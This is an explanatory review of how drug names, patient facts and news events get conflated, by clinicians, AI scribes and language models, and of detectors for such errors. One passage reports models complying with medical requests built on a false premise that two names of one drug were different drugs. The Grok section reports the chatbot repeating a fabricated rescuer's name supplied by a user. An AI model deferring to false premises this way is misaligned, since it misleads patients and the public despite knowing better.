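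WHO gives each new drug substance a generic name for use worldwide, and two of its naming rules conflict. Names should be distinctive in sound and spelling, but related drugs should also share a stem. A doctor who has never prescribed montelukast can tell from "-lukast" that it treats asthma and how it works, but the shared ending also makes the drug easier to confuse with other "-lukast" drugs.

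In a 2015 study, Bryan and colleagues measured the similarity of names by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The distance between mercaptopurine, which has 14 letters, and mercaptamine is 4. The names differ only where the first has "opur" and the second has "am", so two substitutions and two deletions turn the first into the second.

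One study compared a random sample of 71 generic drug names with all 7,111 single-word names. In 1,463 of the 504,881 pairs, the two names were within four edits of each other, and the closest pairs were the most likely to share a stem.

| Edit distance | Pairs | Share of pairs with a common stem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 19 | 84.2% |
| 3 | 240 | 62.9% |
| 4 | 1,202 | 25.7% |

Edit distance is a poor guide to which drugs people confuse. Turning hydromorphone into morphine takes six edits (deleting "hydro" and changing an "o" to an "i"), so by this measure the pair is less alike than the two mercapto- drugs. Yet hydromorphone and morphine were one of the pairs most often confused in Pennsylvania. In one US emergency department, a distracted nurse gave an elderly man 10 mg of hydromorphone instead of morphine, and he stopped breathing on his way home and died. The Pennsylvania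 advisory mentions two causes that have little to do with spelling. Some staff believed that hydromorphone was the generic name for morphine, and both drugs came in prefilled syringes of the same strengths.

Safety bodies recommend mixed-case ("tall-man") lettering for some pairs of similar drug names, such as predniSONE and prednisoLONE, so that the capitals highlight the difference. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, scored 95 of these pairs with software from the US drug regulator, the FDA. The software rates similarity in spelling and in pronunciation, each from 0 to 100, and averages the two. The FDA considers names highly similar if they score 70 or more.

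The average similarity score was 69.5, and 48% of the pairs scored 70 or higher. Scores ranged from 90 for hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone to 46 for metformin and metronidazole. For 72% of the names, the software found another marketed drug whose name was more similar than the listed partner's, so similarity alone can't explain why these pairs are on the lists. Sharing a shelf, a dose or a type of patient may matter as much.

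The evidence that the lettering prevents errors is also weak. Karet cites a systematic review that found it marginally effective. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) found 16 studies of label design, 11 of them on tall-man lettering, but only three of the 16 took place in a healthcare setting. Capitals also can't help when someone says the name aloud.

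### One drug with two names

A language model can mistake two drugs for one, as the infant's doctor did, or fail to recognize that a brand name and a generic name refer to the same drug. Only the first error is conflation, but the second can also be dangerous, for example if a patient takes a double dose under two names. Gallifant and colleagues tested for the second error in 2024 by swapping brand and generic names in medical questions, and the models' scores fell.

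In *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model*, a model recognised 95% of 2,141 trade names. It identified both Atelvia and Actonel as risedronate sodium, which counted as correct. Both brands contain that active ingredient, but patients take Atelvia after breakfast and Actonel before it. An assistant that recorded both brands only by their generic name could name the correct drug but give the wrong instructions for taking it.

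*When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested five models that could match drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly. The researchers asked them for medical advice that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. Three GPT models complied in all 50 cases, and the most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, refused in 21. As in Scientist QA, the models failed to apply facts that they could supply when asked directly. The likely cause was a tendency to comply with requests, so the result is weak evidence of how often models confuse drugs unprompted. The models are also several generations old.

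### What a model infers from a name's ending

The closest test of the first problem is *What's in a Name?* by Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026). They attached real drug endings to meaningless beginnings, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, about them. The models were much more likely to describe a real class of drug for these names than for wholly meaningless ones such as "dimiglimto", even when "non-existent drug" was one of the options. Larger models did this more in the multiple-choice test. Even a model specialised for medicine accepted nearly every string of letters as a drug.

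A pharmacist might also guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic, because that is what the ending is for. The danger is that a model might describe a real drug in the same way, using its ending instead of facts about that drug. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to the right answer for four versions of each name. In the formula below, the first letter stands for the beginning of the name and the second for the ending, with R for real and N for nonsense:

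ending score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 when the name is real, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when both parts are nonsense. The score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the difference between the real name and nonsense. The researchers averaged this score over ten nonsense variants of each name, and calculated similar scores for the beginning and the whole name.

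The method was applied to 653 real drugs. When Qwen2.5 7B had to choose a definition for each drug, the name's ending was the main influence for 206 drugs and the whole name for 157. For another 250, the model hardly distinguished the real name from nonsense. The whole name mattered more when the model was asked whether a drug worked for a given condition.

OLMo 3 7B misdescribed two drugs with high ending scores. It gave the mechanism of naphazoline for antazoline, and it attributed to seliciclib the targets, trials and evidence of other "-ciclib" cancer drugs. It described minocycline and zolpidem correctly, and for both, the whole name was the main influence. These are four chosen examples from a small model, so they show that such conflation happens but not how often. Antazoline and naphazoline also appear together in some eye drops, so their shared ending may not be the only reason for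 the mix-up.

The pattern resembles overshadowing, with the ending that drug names share overshadowing the beginning that distinguishes them. OLMo's training data are public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appeared. In the definition test, the model relied more on endings for rarer drugs, as expected from overshadowing, but the correlation was only −0.21. In the test about conditions, they found no significant link between ending scores and frequency.

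The models' answers about invented drugs can also combine conflation with fabrication. The researchers examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. In 31% of them, every claim came from real drugs, and in another 47% some claims did. The models' explanations rarely revealed how they had chosen an answer. When OLMo explained its choices for 70 real drugs on which it relied mainly on the ending of the name, it picked the right definition 56 times and mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

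### Misspelled names

Typing errors can introduce nonexistent drug names into patient records. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained two small models to flag such errors. They began with 69,824 names from RxNorm, a standard US drug vocabulary, and created misspellings by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. They tested the models on names from real nursing-home records.

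BERTDrug, the better model on artificial misspellings, had an F1 score of 86 out of 100 on them. Its score fell to 65 on 3,586 nursing-home names, 799 of them misspelled, while the other model, CharBERTDrug, scored 67. CharBERTDrug caught 78% of the misspellings and missed about 176. It also wrongly flagged about 440 correct names, roughly four in ten of all the names it flagged. Brand names caused the most trouble because they follow few spelling patterns. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, did better than both specialised models on most measures on a sample of 200 nursing-home names.

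A conventional spellchecker caught nearly every misspelling, but it treated any name outside its dictionary as an error. It flagged about 70% of the correctly spelled names that were new to all the systems, while BERTDrug flagged 28%.

None of these tools would have helped the infant with cystinosis. The study tested for misspelled names, and "mercaptopurine" was the correct spelling of the wrong drug's name.

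Correcting a misspelling can cause conflation. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a hospital patient who said she took "Plaxil". She meant Plavix, which prevents blood clots, but the doctor understood Paxil, an antidepressant, and she was severely disoriented for several days. Software that picked the nearest spelling would have made the same mistake, because "Plaxil" is one edit away from Paxil and two from Plavix. Her medical history would have been a better guide to which drug she meant.

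### AI note-taking tools

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A scribe can get a drug wrong when it turns speech into text or when it summarises the text.

In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) says the tests used two simulated conversations. Twelve of the scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Nine made up information or suggested steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests.

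These figures count products that made at least one such error, so they don't mean that 60% of notes contain a wrong drug. The press reports don't name the substituted drugs, so we can't tell whether the scribes confused similar names or went wrong in some other way. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) points out that the findings apply to versions in use through summer 2025, so the tools may have improved since.

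English patients have reported similar problems. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes findings by Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, that scribes had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

Diagnoses and body parts can also have easily confused names. Hypothyroidism and hyperthyroidism differ by two letters and need opposite treatments. The ilium is a hip bone, and the ileum is part of the gut. *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations* suggests that models may conflate conditions with shared features or terminology because they learn from statistical associations. This explanation is plausible and fits the findings on drug endings, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how often current models confuse such terms.

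### Facts about the wrong patient

A note can also contain a true medical fact about somebody else. If a patient tells the doctor that her mother had breast cancer, a scribe could record breast cancer in the patient's own history. An assistant that searches a hospital's records could fetch the allergy of another patient with the same name. It could also copy a drug from an earlier visit into today's list after the doctor has stopped it. That last error is outdated information rather than conflation, because it concerns the right patient, but it can cause the same harm.

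Poor binding or a false match between records could put one person's facts in another's record. No published study appears to have counted how often AI tools do this in clinics, and no documented case links such an error to an injury.

Reported incidents are hard to classify. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. Gefen treats the statement as fabricated, although it could have been true of another patient.

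Some errors come from details in the patient's own consultation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations. In one simulated visit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe recorded the splint as applied. Because the clinician had mentioned the splint, a check that only searched the transcript for the word "splint" would have missed the error.

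### Checks in the clinic and the pharmacy

To avoid confusing drugs, hospitals and pharmacies already store products with similar names apart, and ordering software can warn about risky pairs. The patient-safety organisation ECRI recommends scanning barcodes when staff stock or dispense drugs. For names that people often confuse, it also recommends recording the generic name, the brand name and the purpose of the drug. The Pennsylvania advisory likewise recommends that prescribers state the purpose, because most drugs with similar names treat different conditions. For example, a pharmacist who read "mercaptopurine, for cystinosis" would have good reason to call the doctor.

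An AI scribe works before most of these checks take place. If it writes the wrong drug in a note and the doctor prescribes from that note, the order is wrong too. The pharmacist then dispenses the drug ordered, and the barcode matches the order. If the doctor enters the prescription separately, the patient gets the right drug, but the wrong one stays in the note, where another doctor may rely on it.

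Stating the drug's purpose on the order can still catch the error if the purpose comes from the patient's diagnosis. If an AI tool inferred the purpose from the drug's name instead, it would write "mercaptopurine, for leukaemia", and the pharmacist would see nothing odd about the order.

Identity checks have a similar limit. A nurse who asks for a patient's name and date of birth before giving a drug confirms that the right person is in the bed, but not that the allergy in the record is theirs. The doctor who signs the note could notice the error, but may not remember every detail at the end of a long clinic. The patient is more likely to spot it, as the woman who found the mushrooms in her letter did.

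## Confused events and incidents

Unlike patients and drugs, most events have no record number or official name. Reporters may call the same fire "the warehouse fire", "Tuesday's fire" or "the docks tragedy", and they will use much the same words for the next one. A reader or a language model has to compare the details to work out which fire an article is about.

### What makes two events distinct

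*Identity and Granularity of Events in Text* (2017) compares events using a template with five slots: action, time, place, people and objects. Two descriptions can refer to the same event if their slots don't contradict each other. "A warehouse burned in Leeds on Tuesday" and "two people died in a warehouse fire" meet this condition, but they could still describe different fires, just as two records with the same name and no date of birth could belong to different people.

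Recurring events share most of their details. Two shootings in one city may differ only in the date, the street and the victims, whose names often come out later. Earthquakes off one coast can differ mainly in time and strength. On 19 July 2025, a magnitude-7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, led to a tsunami watch for Hawaii, which the authorities cancelled within an hour, according to Big Island Now. Ten days later, a magnitude-8.8 earthquake off the same coast led to a tsunami warning. Anyone who searched that evening for news of Kamchatka, Hawaii and a tsunami could have found both the cancelled watch and the active warning.

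Early reports of a single event also conflict. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A news story in the AI Incident Database reported at least 11 deaths, AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* reported at least 15, and Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again, this time about the Bondi Beach shooting* reported at least 16. Software that treated different death tolls as different events would count three shootings, but ignoring death tolls would remove a detail that could distinguish two separate shootings.

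### Testing whether two reports match

Event coreference is the task of deciding whether two passages describe the same event. The usual test is a collection of news articles called ECB+. Cybulska and Vossen (2014), in *Using a sledgehammer to crack a nut?*, found that an older collection mostly covered one main event in each of its 43 topics, so software could do well by recognising the topic. They added 502 texts about other events of the same types to create ECB+. *Cross-document Coreference Resolution over Predicted Mentions* (2021) gives the example of a topic about celebrities entering rehab, in which some articles concern Tara Reid and others Lindsay Lohan. Because the action is the same, software has to distinguish the events by the person, the date or the clinic.

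Some systems avoided this difficulty by first sorting the articles into groups and then comparing only those in the same group. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (2021) points out that this sorting is nearly perfect on ECB+ because, unlike real news, every topic contains exactly two events. Scores were markedly lower when systems had to handle both events in a topic together.

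A common measure is the B-cubed score, which Bagga and Baldwin proposed in 1998. The software puts reports that it believes describe one event into a cluster. For each report r, let C be the cluster that contains it and E the set of all reports about the event it really describes:

precision(r) = |C ∩ E| / |C|

recall(r) = |C ∩ E| / |E|

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of reports in both sets. The final precision and recall are averages over all the reports. Suppose there are five reports on each of two fires, and the software merges all ten into one cluster. For every report, five of the ten in its cluster are about the same fire as that report, so precision is 0.5. The cluster also contains all five reports about that fire, so recall is 1.

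| Result for the ten reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in one cluster | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One report in the other fire's cluster | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Every report in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Software that treats the two fires as one still gets an F1 of 0.67, twice what it would get by treating every report as a separate fire.

### Language models and mixed news

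Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, tested seven language models on articles from six long-running news stories, one week at a time. One story covered California's wildfires. In the paper's example of a possible error, a model answers a question about injuries in the Dixie Fire with "8 firefighters", a figure from the Bootleg Fire.

In one task, the models had to sort articles by topic, such as a particular fire. Models with 1 to 4 billion weights had a B-cubed F1 of 86 out of 100 when the researchers supplied one article for each development in a story, but 68 when they supplied up to ten. Models with 70 billion weights or more stayed between 82 and 87. As the table shows, a model that scores in that range can still include a report about the wrong event.

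Even when given a summary of the key facts for each development, the large models produced the right number of clusters in at most 51% of cases. It is unclear whether they merged topics more often than they split them, because the paper defines "over-clustering" as producing too many clusters but later describes it as merging. The models date from about 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Merging two events can also give one of them the other's date. *NTS-CoT* (2026) describes a system that builds news timelines by asking a language model whether two summaries concern the same event. The system then gives each cluster of matching summaries its most frequent date. If the model merged seven summaries of a fire on 3 March with three of another fire on 9 March, the timeline would show one fire, on 3 March. This resembles overshadowing, but it results from counting dates.

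Giving a model news articles can lead it to confuse one event with another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a model that was asked for a forecast about MATS. The model correctly identified MATS as a recurring academic programme when it had no news articles, but with them it misidentified MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its forecast.

### Seeing damage from an earlier disaster

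The best evidence on current models comes from disaster images. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair had one image of intact buildings before the disaster and one of damaged buildings after it. The researchers asked whether the buildings were damaged, and varied only a sentence naming a place, which came before the question. In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in an image of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage once the request named the port.

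| Place named in the request | Damage reported on intact buildings | Damage reported on damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |

When the request also gave the disaster's date, the rate for intact buildings rose to 21.6%. That date was wrong for images taken before the disaster, so part of the rise may be due to reliance on the request. But adding the date also increased false alarms on images of undamaged areas taken after the disaster, where the date was not misleading in this way.

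Much of the false damage seems to come from a real earlier event, which would make it conflation, although Chen and colleagues describe it as fabricated. They tested this with recent disasters that the models did not recognise. For models with public weights, naming the place and date of an unfamiliar disaster did not increase false alarms. With the same images, naming the place and date of a famous disaster raised the rate from 5.9% to 23.7%. Several of these models also gave more false alarms for dates exactly twelve months before or after a disaster, so they had apparently linked the disaster to a month without the year. However, the models answered only yes or no, so their answers can't show which event the reported damage came from. They also reported damage in 9.2% of cases when the image was plain grey, so a false alarm can occur without the model misreading a building.

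In a simulation, the models had to send one rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it, rather than the damaged site, had the name of a place known for a disaster. The simulation had no human analyst to correct the model, but it shows how such an error could leave people without help, especially in places with no famous disasters, where the models also missed more real damage.

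### Grok and the Bondi Beach shooting

People asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about videos and photographs of the attack at Bondi Beach. Many of these showed Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander who had taken a gun from one of the attackers. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* and Engadget describe several wrong answers, only some of which involve another real event or person.

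| Grok's answer | What it belonged to | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of the attack showed Cyclone Alfred | A storm on the Australian coast earlier in 2025 | Conflation |
| Details of the attack mixed with a shooting at Brown University | A shooting in Rhode Island | Conflation |
| A picture of Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage held by Hamas | Apparently another real man | Conflation |
| A video of Ahmed showed a man climbing a palm tree | No such video identified | Unclear |
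| "Edward Crabtree" disarmed the gunman | Nobody | Fabrication by a website |

In the Crabtree story, Grok repeated an invented name rather than confusing two men. AAP traced the name to a website created on the day of the attack. According to Information Age, Grok at first named Ahmed correctly, but gave the false name after a user supplied the text of the fraudulent article. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also made a mistake, initially telling journalists that the rescuer was Jewish, according to another news story in the AI Incident Database.

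A false caption can have the same effect as a false article. In March 2026, Grok told a user that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a fire in Tel Aviv, as its caption also claimed. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the video to the Glasgow fire but did not identify any fire in Tel Aviv, so the error can't be called a confusion of two events.

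These answers denied Ahmed credit for what he had done and misled people about an attack that had just happened. The news reports don't describe anyone making an emergency decision because of the answers.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on event safety, decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. After public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report so that it could reconsider the decision. The police wrote that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

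The chief inspector of constabulary confirmed in a letter to the Home Secretary that no such match took place (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). One interviewee told his inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that AI was not the source, then confirmed in writing that it was.

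The match never took place, so Copilot's claim was a fabrication. Copilot may have combined two real matches, since West Ham played Olympiacos and Maccabi played in Poland on that date. But many European clubs play on the same evenings, so the shared date could be a coincidence.

Two other errors in the police report look more like conflation. One is the claim that 5,000 officers were deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the British police only when discussing an Israeli national team match in Paris. If the commanders remember correctly, the report gives a real figure for the wrong match. Guildford called the number a "professional assumption", and neither Cooke nor the Committee traces it to AI, so people may have made this mistake without using AI.

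The police also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal, so the accusation reversed the roles. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that some of the claims about Amsterdam came from an AI search, but doesn't make clear whether this was one of them.

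The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group made that decision on 16 October and received the report about a week later. But a police letter dated 10 October already contained some information from an AI search. The group also had other reasons for concern, including the risk of protests, so it might have reached the same decision with accurate information.

The Committee questioned the force's commitment to accuracy, partly because of Guildford's incorrect answers about AI. It said the ban and the failure to consult local Jewish people beforehand were the main causes of the harm to relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that Guildford, who has since left his post, and three others are under investigation for gross misconduct, and that the force has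 barred AI from similar intelligence work.

### Warnings and accident investigations

In an emergency, an answer about the wrong event can be dangerous within minutes. During the tsunami warning of July 2025, Grok told a user that Hawaii was safe while the warning was still active. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that four minutes later Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Grok could have confused the warning with a watch that authorities had cancelled ten days earlier, but nobody has traced the error to it. The Star does not report that anyone stayed in danger because of the answer.

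Elmas (2025), in *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake*, found that people were sharing videos of earlier disasters as if they showed the tsunami that followed the earthquake. A chatbot that relied on those posts could attribute flooding from another year to this tsunami, even if it read every caption correctly.

*Link Prediction for Event Logs in the Process Industry* (2025) draws on research into event coreference to connect entries in industrial logs. No documented case shows an AI system misleading an investigation by merging two accidents, but it could happen. Suppose a pump at a chemical plant leaks in March because of a worn seal, and again in June because a worker fitted the wrong part. If software merges the two leaks, investigators may blame only the worn seal and leave the wrong part in place. They would also count one leak instead of two, and so miss that the pump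 keeps failing.

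## Detecting conflation

An engineer who suspects that software has conflated two pump leaks can check the logs. But people reading a chatbot's answer rarely have a reason to suspect conflation, so researchers have built detectors that score answers automatically. Most of these detectors look for false statements of any kind, and they differ mainly in what they examine.

| Kind of detector | What goes in | What comes out |
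|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Several answers to the same question | A measure of how much they differ |
| Probe | The model's activations (internal numbers) as it answers | A probability that the answer, or one word of it, is wrong |
| Evidence check | The answer and one or more documents | A score for how well the documents support the answer |

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

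### Why repeated answers can agree on an error

SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and checks whether the extra answers support the original one. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Leeds" and "the city of Leeds" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose we ask a model ten times what Ellen Marsh of Leeds does for a living, and each time it answers either "nurse" or "bookkeeper". If the answers split five to five, H is 1. If all ten answers are the same, H is 0, whichever job they name.

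Comparing repeated answers works well when a model is guessing, because an invented birthday tends to change from one answer to the next. But this check can miss an overshadowed fact, because the same imbalance in the model's weights affects every attempt, so the model can give the bookkeeper's job each time.

A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable way to detect conflation. Hu and colleagues recorded it in Scientist QA, a test in which models choose between two similar scientists. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat's confidence averaged 84.9 for both right and wrong answers. The confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with less reasoning was more informative, averaging 97.4 when it was right and 76.2 when it was wrong, but a user would have to know in advance whether their model's confidence differed in this way.

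### The comparison on Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues ran eight detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to Scientist QA. The last column covers only questions for which they had separately confirmed that the model had learned the decisive fact about both scientists.

| Detector | Kind | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement | .528 | .518 |
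| SeSE | Disagreement | .552 | .560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement | .580 | .593 |
| ICR Probe | Probe | .569 | .573 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | Probe | .646 | .730 |
| SAPLMA | Probe | .657 | .671 |
| MiniCheck, one candidate | Evidence check | .809 | .717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Evidence check | .987 | .926 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance on Scientist QA. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports .910 for semantic entropy with the same Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. The two teams may have set the method up differently, but a drop that large suggests that repetition doesn't expose the kind of errors found in Scientist QA.

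The probes did somewhat better, and one reached .730 where the model knew both facts, which is about as good as checking the answer against one scientist's profile. So the activations seem to hold some trace of the error in these cases, though not enough to rely on.

The contrastive check tests the answer against the evidence on both candidates. It scored .987, but only the evidence checks received the scientists' complete profiles, the source of the questions and the answer key. A checker with both profiles is more or less answering the question again with the source material available, which was easy for the commercial models. Hu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a comparison on equal terms. Comparing the two evidence checks, which scored .809 and .987, is fairer and suggests that the second candidate's profile adds a lot even when the first is complete.

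All of these scores also come from a single model with 8 billion weights. The table doesn't show whether a larger model would make fewer errors that are easy to catch, or whether its activations would separate right from wrong more clearly.

### A contrastive check on two namesakes

Suppose an assistant has found a report of the 2019 fraud trial and claims that the woman convicted was Ellen Marsh, the nurse. A checker compares the details in the report with a profile of each woman. (All the details are invented.)

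| Detail in the trial report | Nurse's profile | Bookkeeper's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Called Ellen Marsh | Matches | Matches |
| In her forties | Matches | Matches |
| Once worked for a hospital | Matches | Matches (in its accounts office) |
| Lived in Bristol | Not mentioned | Matches |
| Kept a company's books | Not mentioned | Matches |
| Share of details supported | 3/5 | 5/5 |

The claim looks acceptable when checked against the nurse's profile alone. Three details match and nothing contradicts it, since a staff profile is unlikely to mention that she had never lived in Bristol. If the checker accepts any claim with more than half of its details supported, this one passes. The contrastive check subtracts the bookkeeper's score from the nurse's (0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4) and rejects the claim because the report fits the bookkeeper better.

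The comparison can favour whichever woman has more written about her, because a long profile supports more details than a short one. It can also go wrong if the report concerns a third Ellen Marsh, because one of the two profiles will still match better. In Scientist QA, one of the two candidates was always right, but a checker for real use would need to be able to answer "neither".

### Checking an answer against the model's own facts

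Hu and colleagues suggest a consistency check that needs no documents. The system would ask the model about each candidate separately and see whether its answers agree with its original choice. They leave testing the check to future work, but their published counts allow an estimate for GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, which made 300 errors on 2,925 questions.

| Separate replies about the two scientists | Questions | Errors among them |
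|---|---|---|
| Point to the other scientist | 168 | 159 |
| Point to neither, because the replies are the same for both | 362 | 133 |
| Point to the scientist the model chose | 2,395 | 8 |

If the system raised an alarm only when the replies contradicted the choice, it would catch 159 of the 300 errors, and 95% of its alarms would be right. If it also raised one when the replies pointed to neither scientist, it would catch 292 errors, but 55% of its 530 alarms would be right.

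That is a good result for a check that relies on the same model's memory, and it follows from the earlier finding that models have often learned the facts they fail to apply. But the researchers supplied both names and knew which fact was decisive. When the daughter asks about her mother's nurse, the system has only one name and no information about which fact to check.

### Better scores on other tests

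Several teams report higher scores for detectors that answer without using documents. Those scores are evidence about detecting conflation only if the test sets contained conflation errors.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score each token as a model writes. A linear probe multiplies a token's activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

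p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels by searching the web for each name, date, citation and similar item in long answers and marking whether it found support. On answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe scored .87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers scored .90, compared with .71 for semantic entropy. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports further gains.

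The paper describes its targets as fabricated names, dates and citations. It also notes that many factual errors falsely connect real entities, which leaves no single false item to flag. The claim that the nurse was convicted is such an error. The labelling might even have counted it as correct, since a web search for "Ellen Marsh", "fraud" and "2019" finds a genuine report. The labels did cover some false connections, because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute the error to one item.

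The labels were noisy. When the team inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, labelled 18,785 items in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 and found 15% of the items false. They then used 17 other models to score how uncertain each item looked. Methods based only on the probability of each token flagged too many items, partly because names and other informative words are hard to predict even when they are correct. Methods that took the context into account did better. But none of these methods, which don't check outside evidence, worked well on biographies with less than 10% false items, where every method's F1 was only about 0.2.

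HalluEntity's labels record only whether an item is true or false. One biography gives the actor Lanny Flaherty a false birth date, and the labels don't show whether the model made the date up or took it from somebody else. The labels are also based on facts checked one at a time, as in FActScore, so they could miss the merged biographies that D-FActScore was designed to catch.

The best evidence that probes can detect conflation comes from Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Gemma 2 9B into 131,072 features per layer. They then calculated how much each feature raised the wrong answer's score relative to the right answer's, and kept the 100 most influential. A simple classifier on those features scored .929 on HaluEval questions and .804 on TriviaQA, which it had not seen in training.

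Half of the errors in the HaluEval sample were wrong numbers and half were wrong entities. One feature was most active when the model swapped Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and another when it swapped Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates. These errors look like facts moved between similar people. A third feature was active on answers that always gave the year 1993, which looks more like a default guess. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two kinds of error, so much of the detector's .929 score could come from catching wrong numbers.

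The same paper tested three of the detectors from the Scientist QA table.

| Detector | Scientist QA (Llama 3.1 8B) | HaluEval (Gemma 2 9B) | TriviaQA (Gemma 2 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | .528 | .628 | .719 |
| SelfCheckGPT | .580 | .638 | .635 |
| SAPLMA | .657 | .791 | .643 |

Most scores were lower on Scientist QA, as one would expect if conflation is harder to detect than other errors. But the models also differ, and SAPLMA did no better on TriviaQA, so the table is only suggestive. A proper test would take one model's errors, check whether each false claim is true of another entity, and score the detectors separately on the claims that are and those that aren't. None of these test sets has the labels this requires.

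### Predicting overshadowing before the answer

A system can also check for likely conflation before the model generates any text. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without it. If removing a distinguishing word barely changes those probabilities, something else in the prompt has probably overshadowed it.

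Suppose a model given the prompt "Ellen Marsh of Leeds works as a" assigns "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.60, and 0.66 when "Leeds" is removed. The log ratio, ln(0.60/0.66), is about −0.1, so the town has hardly any influence and the system should raise an alarm. If the model used the town properly, the probability might be 0.05 with "Leeds" and 0.66 without it, a log ratio of about −2.6. The full method also adjusts for words that become likely only when the prompt is complete, since these suggest that the distinguishing word does have an effect.

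The F1 scores ranged from 42 to 84 out of 100, depending on the model and the task. These scores are less impressive given how often the models were wrong. On a set of questions about celebrities, Llama 2 7B was wrong 83% of the time and the method scored 74. A detector that flagged every question would have scored about 91, because it would have caught every error and 83% of its flags would have been correct. The method beat that baseline for a smaller model, Phi-2, on random strings, where it scored 64 to 84 and flagging every question would have scored 55 to 65.

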